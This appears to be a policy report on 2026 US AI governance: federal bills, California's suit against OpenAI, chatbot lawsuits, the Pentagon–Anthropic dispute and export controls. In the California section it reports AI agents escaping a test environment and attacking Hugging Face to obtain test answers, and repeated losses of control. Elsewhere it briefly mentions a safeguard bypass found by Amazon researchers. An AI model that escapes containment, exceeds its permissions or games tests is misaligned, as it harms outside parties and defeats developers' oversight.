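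In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations asked the Senate for mandatory standards and independent audits, and urged Congress not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones (ARI, 2026). The original FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with Democratic support, would have set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees by mid-September, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

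By December the main proposals had changed direction. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-sponsor, had revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that neither her version nor its two main competitors would override stronger state laws.

### Who could block a dangerous model

None of these bills is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on what it would take to stop a model. Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October after the company circulated it in Congress, would leave the final decision to a judge.

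| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | The government | A judgement that the model is dangerous, without binding federal safety standards to measure it against |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | The government, by withholding approval | The developer has to win approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The commerce secretary | A judgement that the model is unacceptably dangerous |
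| Anthropic's draft | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Proof of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |

The main difference is who bears the burden while the evidence is uncertain. Under the MONITOR Act, the hypothetical developer would lose sales until it had satisfied the regulator. Under Anthropic's draft, it could sell the model while the government tried to convince a judge, which would leave the public to bear the risk.

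The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were used, even internally. Officials could limit how fast a developer's models improve, and Hashim and colleagues think this power would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these orders as a response to "serious and immediate danger". Most other measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI progress.

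Anthropic's draft bill would allow a model to be blocked only if the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls. Developers could pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

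*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out the critics' case against the draft bill. Evaluators could certify themselves, so Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The judge would not have to defer to the government or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving it on sale. The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI and prevent state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it might make dangerous models harder to stop.

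It makes sense to involve a judge, because an administration with the power to block any model could use it against a company that had refused its demands or supported its opponents, and Anthropic was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. But a judge could guard against this under a lower standard of proof, for instance by reviewing an emergency order within days. The high threshold and the ban on state action also protect developers from regulators acting in good faith.

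Anthropic first defended the draft as "sensible policies". After criticism, its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Dario Amodei's November plan was stricter on both state laws and the government's power to intervene. The criticism may have caused that change, but the political mood had also shifted, and a company loses little by endorsing stricter bills when none is close to passing.

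### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. They were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and they reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and its business on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

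One of the two general laws the case relies on, California's Unfair Competition Law, forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If he wins on this point, companies will face more risk both in making voluntary safety claims and in breaking them, so cautious lawyers may advise developers to promise less.

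Bonta also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. This claim looks harder to prove, since the July attack mainly affected one company, but Bonta argues in the complaint that future incidents could threaten anything connected to the internet. Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends. California courts made paint companies pay to remove lead from homes, while in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment over opioids.

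SB 53 might have been an awkward basis for the suit because it counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is hurt or killed. It does also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money it obtained improperly and surrender any resulting profits. He also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The maximum for the two defendants would be $400,000 if the court counted the 80 incidents as 80 violations, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. Judges can set a much lower amount, but in 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants. A court order to stop certain tests could cost OpenAI more than the penalties, because it would delay new models.

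OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own.

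Bonta and OpenAI also disagree about how much the company has cooperated. Bonta's office secured access in 2025, but he accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. OpenAI had begun to tighten its test environments before he sued, so the lawsuit cannot have prompted those improvements, though the fear of one may have contributed.

### Deaths and chatbots

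Lawsuits over chatbots have already changed products. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

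The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that Adam got around its safeguards and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits followed in November. No chatbot death case seems to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

State governments have since sued too. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026, and its attorney general called the case the first of its kind led by a state (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026). The claims include negligence and the strict liability that Strine favours, and the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). By mid-November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT.

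OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued and introduced them in September 2025. It later began estimating users' ages to apply stricter settings to teenagers. Character.AI went further that November and barred under-18s, who it said made up less than 10% of its users, from open-ended conversations. Regulators and senators were pressing both companies at the same time, so the lawsuits were probably not the only reason for these changes.

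These suits involved identifiable victims, saved conversations and a product the company could change within weeks. If an escaped AI agent destroyed a person's hospital records, that person might never learn which developer was responsible. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against outsiders, but a victim would still have to trace the attack to a particular model.

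## Who decides how the military may use an AI model

Officials can sometimes pressure an AI company to change its behaviour without a law, because the government is also a customer. In 2026 the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and told other suppliers to avoid it. The company had refused to let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a human decision.

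### Three ways to limit a customer

Suppose an army wants to use a developer's model to choose targets for armed drones and fire on them with no human involved. The developer could refuse to sell the army anything, sell the model with a usage restriction (a contract term that forbids this use), or train the model to refuse such requests.

| | What happens when a commander wants the forbidden use | Who can override the limit |
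|---|---|---|
| Refusal to sell | She has no model and must find another supplier | The government, if it can legally compel a sale |
| Usage restriction | The model does as she asks, and the developer may later sue or end the contract | The commander, by breaking the contract |
| Limit built into the model | The model refuses, perhaps in the middle of an operation | Whoever can retrain the model, replace it or trick it |

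Anthropic's two restrictions on the Pentagon were contract terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company had no technical means of enforcing them, because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and could not change a model or switch it off after delivering it. If an officer had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or a contractor. But Claude also has built-in limits, such as one against helping to make biological weapons, and these became important in court.

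### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

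That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. This has a practical benefit, since a department with several AI suppliers would otherwise have to check each task against several companies' policies. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put similar wording in all its contracts for AI services.

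Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to select and attack targets on its own, given the harm a mistake could cause. He also argued that AI had changed surveillance in ways that "existing law was not written to address". For three months he and Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the talks, exchanged draft wording by email. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

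Both sides also made their case in public. On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept its terms. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from government work, or invoke the Defense Production Act. Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the Act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. Hegseth was therefore threatening to treat Claude as either a danger to national security or essential to it. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

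At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped Amazon and Google, which both sell to the Pentagon, from renting computers to Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed it.

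Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close".

### What the two statutes allow

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two procurement statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
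| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it | Much the same, but also extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the Pentagon can exclude the supplier from | Sensitive national security systems, such as those that command forces | Its purchases of information technology more generally, including subcontracts |
| Required steps | A written finding that no less intrusive measure will do, and notice to Congress | A similar finding, and a chance for the supplier to respond, which can come afterwards in an emergency |
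| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked | In force |

Section 4713 is the more disruptive statute for contractors. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* notes that it can cover a product they use to perform a Pentagon contract, even if they never deliver that product. A contractor that finds Claude in such work has three business days to report it. But neither statute lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor from using Claude for unrelated business.

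### The rulings

Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, heard the challenge to section 3252 and the two social-media orders, and on 26 March she temporarily blocked all three. The Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* (2026) quotes her rejecting "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government. A week later the agency that buys technology for much of the government restored access to Claude, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

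On 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They did not yet decide whether the designation was lawful, a matter that raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. They weighed the harm to Anthropic against the prospect of judges managing how the military buys AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes their description of the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

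In her final judgment on 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of the claims. She found that officials had retaliated against the company for its speech, punished it without first letting it respond, and misused a statute aimed at covert sabotage, when Anthropic had disagreed with them openly. The Pentagon's entire justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". His main technical concern was that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, a claim the government's lawyers no longer defended. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage, because they had nearly signed a new contract with Anthropic and had been discussing since April how agencies could use Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability.

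On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk and had given Anthropic a fair opportunity to contest it. He held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for rejecting "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

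Trump appointed both judges in the majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. But a Republican president also appointed Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington. The wording of the statutes explains some of the difference between the courts, since it is easier to call Anthropic "any person" than "an adversary". It can't explain why they disagreed about free speech, because both courts were applying the same Constitution to the same events.

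On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the panel relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest the statute was meant for other threats. The court had not decided on the request by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

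### The government's case against a supplier's veto

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its reasoning, which together with the Pentagon's own position comes to this:

1. Decisions about war belong to officials who are accountable to the president and the public.
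2. A supplier that can withhold a vital technology, alter it or attach conditions to it can influence those decisions.
3. That influence is dangerous even if the supplier never intends sabotage.
4. The military should therefore insist on all lawful uses and keep suppliers who refuse out of its systems.

The claim about accountability is persuasive. Congress can question Hegseth and cut his budget, and voters can replace the president he serves. Amodei answers to a board, which answers to trustees and shareholders. Companies will also sometimes refuse for reasons that Anthropic's supporters would not like. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. It would be hard to write a rule that allowed Anthropic's refusal but prevented Musk's.

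A supplier's influence depends on the kind of limit it uses. The D.C. Circuit stressed that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case in the record, from 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the public-health agency, was using the ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem. The model did fail a government user in this case, but the failure had nothing to do with the two restrictions in the contract.

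The courts also disagreed about an incident during a military operation, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a conversation with a Pentagon software contractor. News reports in February linked this to the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Katsas described a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had not tried to stop anything, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Questioning a use is much less than vetoing it, but officers who heard about the question from a contractor understandably wondered what would come next.

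The last step of the argument is the weakest. The Pentagon could free itself of Anthropic's conditions by no longer buying Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help. The government answered that Claude might still reach its systems inside other contractors' products. That worry is reasonable, but it does not appear in Michael's memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already cover subcontractors. An early analysis in Lawfare concluded that the designation went beyond the statute, though it accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about supplier reliability.

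### A restriction in the middle of a battle

The government's best example is a base under attack by aircraft and drones faster than its staff can assess them, where the commander wants Claude to choose the targets and fire. If a prohibition on this is built into the model, Claude may refuse, and people may die while she looks for an alternative. If the prohibition is only in the contract, Claude will try to do as she asks, and lawyers can argue later about her breach. A contract term like Anthropic's would therefore not endanger the base, though it would do little to restrain the commander.

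According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders made a different proposal in December 2025, under which the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. Lin treated this as an offer to relax the restrictions, but Michael's memo called it "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael has a point here, because the offer, however well meant, would have let an executive decide by telephone whether soldiers could use a weapon. It would be safer to agree on exceptions in advance, such as for defence against incoming missiles.

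Anthropic's warning about reliability would still matter in such a case. If Claude can't tell an enemy aircraft from an airliner, the airliner is in danger even if the commander has a legal right to use Claude. But the Pentagon tests each model before deploying it, so it can judge reliability for itself.

### Anthropic's case for keeping the restrictions

Anthropic's argument also has four parts:

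1. A company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe.
2. Claude is not reliable enough to kill without human supervision.
3. The law has not caught up with what AI makes possible in surveillance, so "lawful" is too weak a safeguard.
4. The government may choose another supplier, but it may not punish a company for defending its terms in public.

Companies can ordinarily decline a sale, although Congress can limit that freedom, as it did in the Defense Production Act. Anthropic's claim about weapons is technical, and better models could make it obsolete. The company would then have to drop the restriction or find another reason for it. Its claim about surveillance is partly political. Knowing how Claude works helps Anthropic predict what a surveillance system could do, but it gives the company no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have.

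The argument against punishment does not depend on the others, because a judge could think both restrictions foolish and still find it illegal to blacklist a company for defending them. But Anthropic's speech is hard to separate from its refusal. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it had tolerated years of Amodei's public warnings about AI. Lin replied that the restrictions had also existed for two years, and that nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public.

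The timing fits both accounts, since the final refusal and the public quarrel happened in the same week. The Pentagon might well have ended its own contracts over the refusal alone, but the refusal does much less to explain why the housing regulator and the Treasury also had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic. His post about the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric" supports Lin's view of the motive.

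### Lawful surveillance that nobody has tried before

A government agency could buy location records and browsing histories for millions of Americans from commercial data brokers, then ask Claude to work out who attended protests, whom those people met and what they are likely to do next. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location records from a phone company, but government agencies have taken the view that they can buy similar data without one. In the past, no agency had enough analysts to study everybody this closely, but AI could remove that obstacle without any change in the law.

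Under "all lawful uses", the agency could go ahead if its own lawyers approved. The government's argument that accountable officials should decide is weak here, because legislators never considered such a programme and voters may not know that it exists. Under Anthropic's restriction, the agency would at least have to break a contract or find another model to go ahead while Congress considered the matter.

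But the restriction would be a poor substitute for a law. Anthropic couldn't see the prompts, so it might never discover a breach. The word "mass" also doesn't specify how many people an agency may watch. And an agency could use a competitor's model instead, unless every good supplier refused.

### What the rivals accepted

Several competitors were willing to sell. xAI agreed to allow all lawful uses of its models on classified systems in the week of the deadline. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February, hours after Trump's order.

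OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" but said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had addressed them differently. Its model would run only in the cloud, OpenAI would keep control of its safety systems, and some of its security-cleared staff would stay involved. The contract barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. This restriction is narrower than it sounds because Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI said the contract referred to laws and policies as they stood at the time, so later changes could not weaken it.

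In the staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei also called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his company's customer, but OpenAI's own users and employees criticized the arrangement too. Within days Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI had rushed the announcement, and OpenAI and the Pentagon added new terms. These prohibited intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from brokers. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use the service.

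The Pentagon had therefore accepted a surveillance restriction from OpenAI similar to the one it had just punished Anthropic for keeping. Perhaps officials cared more about who had challenged them than about the restriction itself, but the two restrictions differed. OpenAI's was tied to existing law, and its use of the word "intentional" leaves room for surveillance that an agency describes as incidental. The full contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the differences matter.

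Google, which had dropped its pledge against weapons work in 2025, went less far than OpenAI in limiting military use. In April 2026 The Information reported that Google had signed a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement reportedly described mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight as unintended uses, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations. Some Google and OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities.

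### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost its Pentagon contracts, including whatever remained of the $200 million agreement. It told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that more than 100 business customers had asked about the consequences of working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. If all the government's measures had remained in force, the company expected to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

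That larger loss does not seem to have happened. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month, and Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, even the full $100 million a year from the Pentagon agreement would have been about 0.15% of its revenue. The publicity also brought in customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store the day after the deadline.

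In February, though, Amodei could not have known that a judge would intervene or that the company would grow so quickly. He kept the restrictions even though he was risking billions of dollars and the president's hostility. AI companies have kept few of their safety promises when doing so looked likely to cost this much.

### Did the courts protect the restrictions?

Neither court gave the two restrictions much protection. Lin protected Anthropic's right to argue for them without facing a government-wide ban, but she left the Pentagon free to choose a supplier without such terms. A government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish removing Claude by 30 September, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. Even if Anthropic won completely in Washington, the Pentagon would not have to sign another contract with it.

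Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Anthropic can go on calling for limits on military AI, but if it insists on them as a condition of sale, the Pentagon can exclude the company from its own work and from other contractors' work. A small supplier that depends on defence contracts might then give up its restrictions before anyone threatens it, and no court would review what happened.

The surveillance clause OpenAI added in March may be the dispute's most useful result for the public, since it applies to a model the Pentagon is using. It probably would not exist if Anthropic had quietly agreed. But the Pentagon and OpenAI can change their contract whenever they both want. Only Congress could write a restriction that applied to every supplier's model, so that the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing suppliers.

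## Secrecy, the race with China and oversight of security officials

The Pentagon's best argument against Anthropic's restrictions was that officials, unlike a supplier, answer to the public. How accountable officials are depends on what their superiors reward and on whether anyone outside the agencies can examine their decisions, which are often secret.

### What security officials are rewarded for

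A security official can fail visibly if an enemy turns out to have a weapon that her own side lacks, or if a technology she allowed abroad is used to attack her country. Congress will ask about either failure for years. If she holds back a harmless product for a month, the delay hurts the company and its customers, but hardly anyone else notices. She also gains by controlling a capability that others lack, because it makes her agency more useful to the president.

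These rewards favour both fast adoption and tight restriction. Suppose the invented developer has a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Officials want it on military networks before the three months of tests are over, but they also want to keep it from foreigners. They can have both if the government gets the model first and helps decide who gets it next. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to show officials a new model up to 30 days before release and work with them to pick "trusted partners" for early access, according to S&P Global (2026).

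Fear of surprise can also lead officials to overrate a rival. In the late 1950s, American intelligence analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

### The race argument, premise by premise

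Officials and companies often give competition with China as a reason for speed. The argument runs as follows:

1. A rival is close behind.
2. Coming second would be dangerous.
3. Safeguards slow the leader down.
4. Safeguards should therefore give way.

Companies also invoke foreign competition. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster.

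China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. This estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, and China may spread its computing over more places, but the gap is very large.

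Developers with far less computing power can still build models nearly as good as the leader's because they learn from published research and from the leader's products. In a technique called distillation, a developer sends a rival's model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of doing this. A leader that releases better models sooner therefore also gives its followers better models to copy.

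A seven-month lead leaves time for some caution. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up about a fifth of it, and three months of tests would use up just over two fifths. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more safety precautions the further ahead it is, so China's shortage of chips is a reason to keep safeguards. However, more progress may now happen in seven months than it used to, if AI research has sped up as much as METR thinks.

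Coming second in the AI race is clearly dangerous for some capabilities. In 2026 American AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. A hostile government that found them first could have kept them secret and used them to read other people's secrets. But that advantage would last only until the victims changed their encryption. A lead also does nothing to prevent accidents. OpenAI is one of the leaders, and its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

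Extra testing slows the leader in the AI race. Protecting a model's weights from theft also takes time, but it preserves the lead, because a rival that steals the weights catches up almost at once. Other safeguards make it possible to release a model. Filters allowed the release of Claude Fable 5, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations.

The conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true, because they leave out how much each safeguard would shrink the lead and how much harm it would prevent. A year's pause by one country might give up too much of its lead, but that would not justify skipping a month of tests or leaving the weights unprotected. Officials in Beijing can make the same argument about America. If both governments accept it, both give up their safeguards and neither gains on the other. An agreement would avoid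 this, but each side would need a way to check what the other was training, which is why the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for tools to make pacing possible.

Chinese developers answer mainly to their own state, although listed companies such as Alibaba also have shareholders to satisfy. Since August 2023, a company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can order changes or suspend the service. The rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", and they exempt systems that the public cannot use. Chinese officials can therefore stop a model more easily than American officials can, but if the state wants a dangerous system, no independent court or newspaper is likely to obstruct it.

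### The export order on Fable 5

American officials have also slowed the leader in the race when they thought it necessary. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order covered the company's own foreign employees and gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone.

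Both sides agree that the order followed a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious this was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers had obtained attack code for only one software flaw, and that every other model the company tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same code.

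If Anthropic's tests are right, the order denied foreign attackers very little that they could not get elsewhere. Officials may still have reasonably feared that a better trick would unlock the rest of the model's abilities, since Anthropic itself considered Mythos 5 better at hacking than any other model. Amazon was also in an awkward position, because it partly owns and supplies Anthropic but had helped to set off an order that cost the company sales.

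The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them. The company also promised officials earlier access to important models, staff to help test them and computing power. Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick described the aim of the talks as "alignment" with American interests.

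### Was it legal?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Rozenshtein adds that American export controls had never before been enforced on access to an AI model.

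Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two main problems with Commerce's order. First, Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence users in a few countries, such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Second, the law treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but it is doubtful that Anthropic releases anything when its model answers a question. A user never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

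Commerce could reply that distillation lets foreigners extract the technology from the answers, but the rules do not count sharing a finished program with a foreigner in America as an export, even though engineers can work backwards from the program to its source code. Rozenshtein finds the legal theory at least plausible, because some answers might themselves be controlled technology. But he also points out that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to cover remote access, which it would hardly have needed to do if existing law clearly covered it.

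A legal-technology company sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, so courts may not settle the question unless Commerce issues another such order. Congress has also exempted export controls from the law that judges ordinarily use to review agencies' decisions, so a challenger usually has to show that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers.

It is also unclear why Commerce chose only Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with similar hacking ability, and Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the order. That is suspicious but does not prove retaliation, since Amazon's report was about Anthropic's model. If the government published its standards, outsiders could see whether officials applied them to everyone, which would help identify retaliation.

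Officials stopped a model in one evening, although none of the bills that would let the government block a dangerous model has passed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar measures could recur, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

### Chip licences for a share of revenue

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The chips included Nvidia's H20, which the administration had restricted on security grounds that April. In December President Trump said he would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for a 25% share.

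A payment to the Treasury does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and the security law gives no reason to charge for a chip that is safe enough to sell. A 25% share of $10 billion in sales is worth $2.5 billion, so an official who refuses a licence also turns down that money. The administration had a genuine security argument for selling, that Chinese companies would otherwise buy from Huawei and help it improve, but that argument does not depend on charging a fee.

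The legal basis was weak, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export-control statute forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the administration turned to a 25% import tariff on chips passing through the United States on their way abroad, which looks less like an export tax. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, because they want the sales. Every chip sold also narrows America's computing lead over China, and that lead is the best reason to think America has time to be careful.

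### Who can examine the agencies

Several bodies and rules are supposed to restrain security officials, and each has had some use on AI.

| Check | What it can compel | A use on AI |
|---|---|---|
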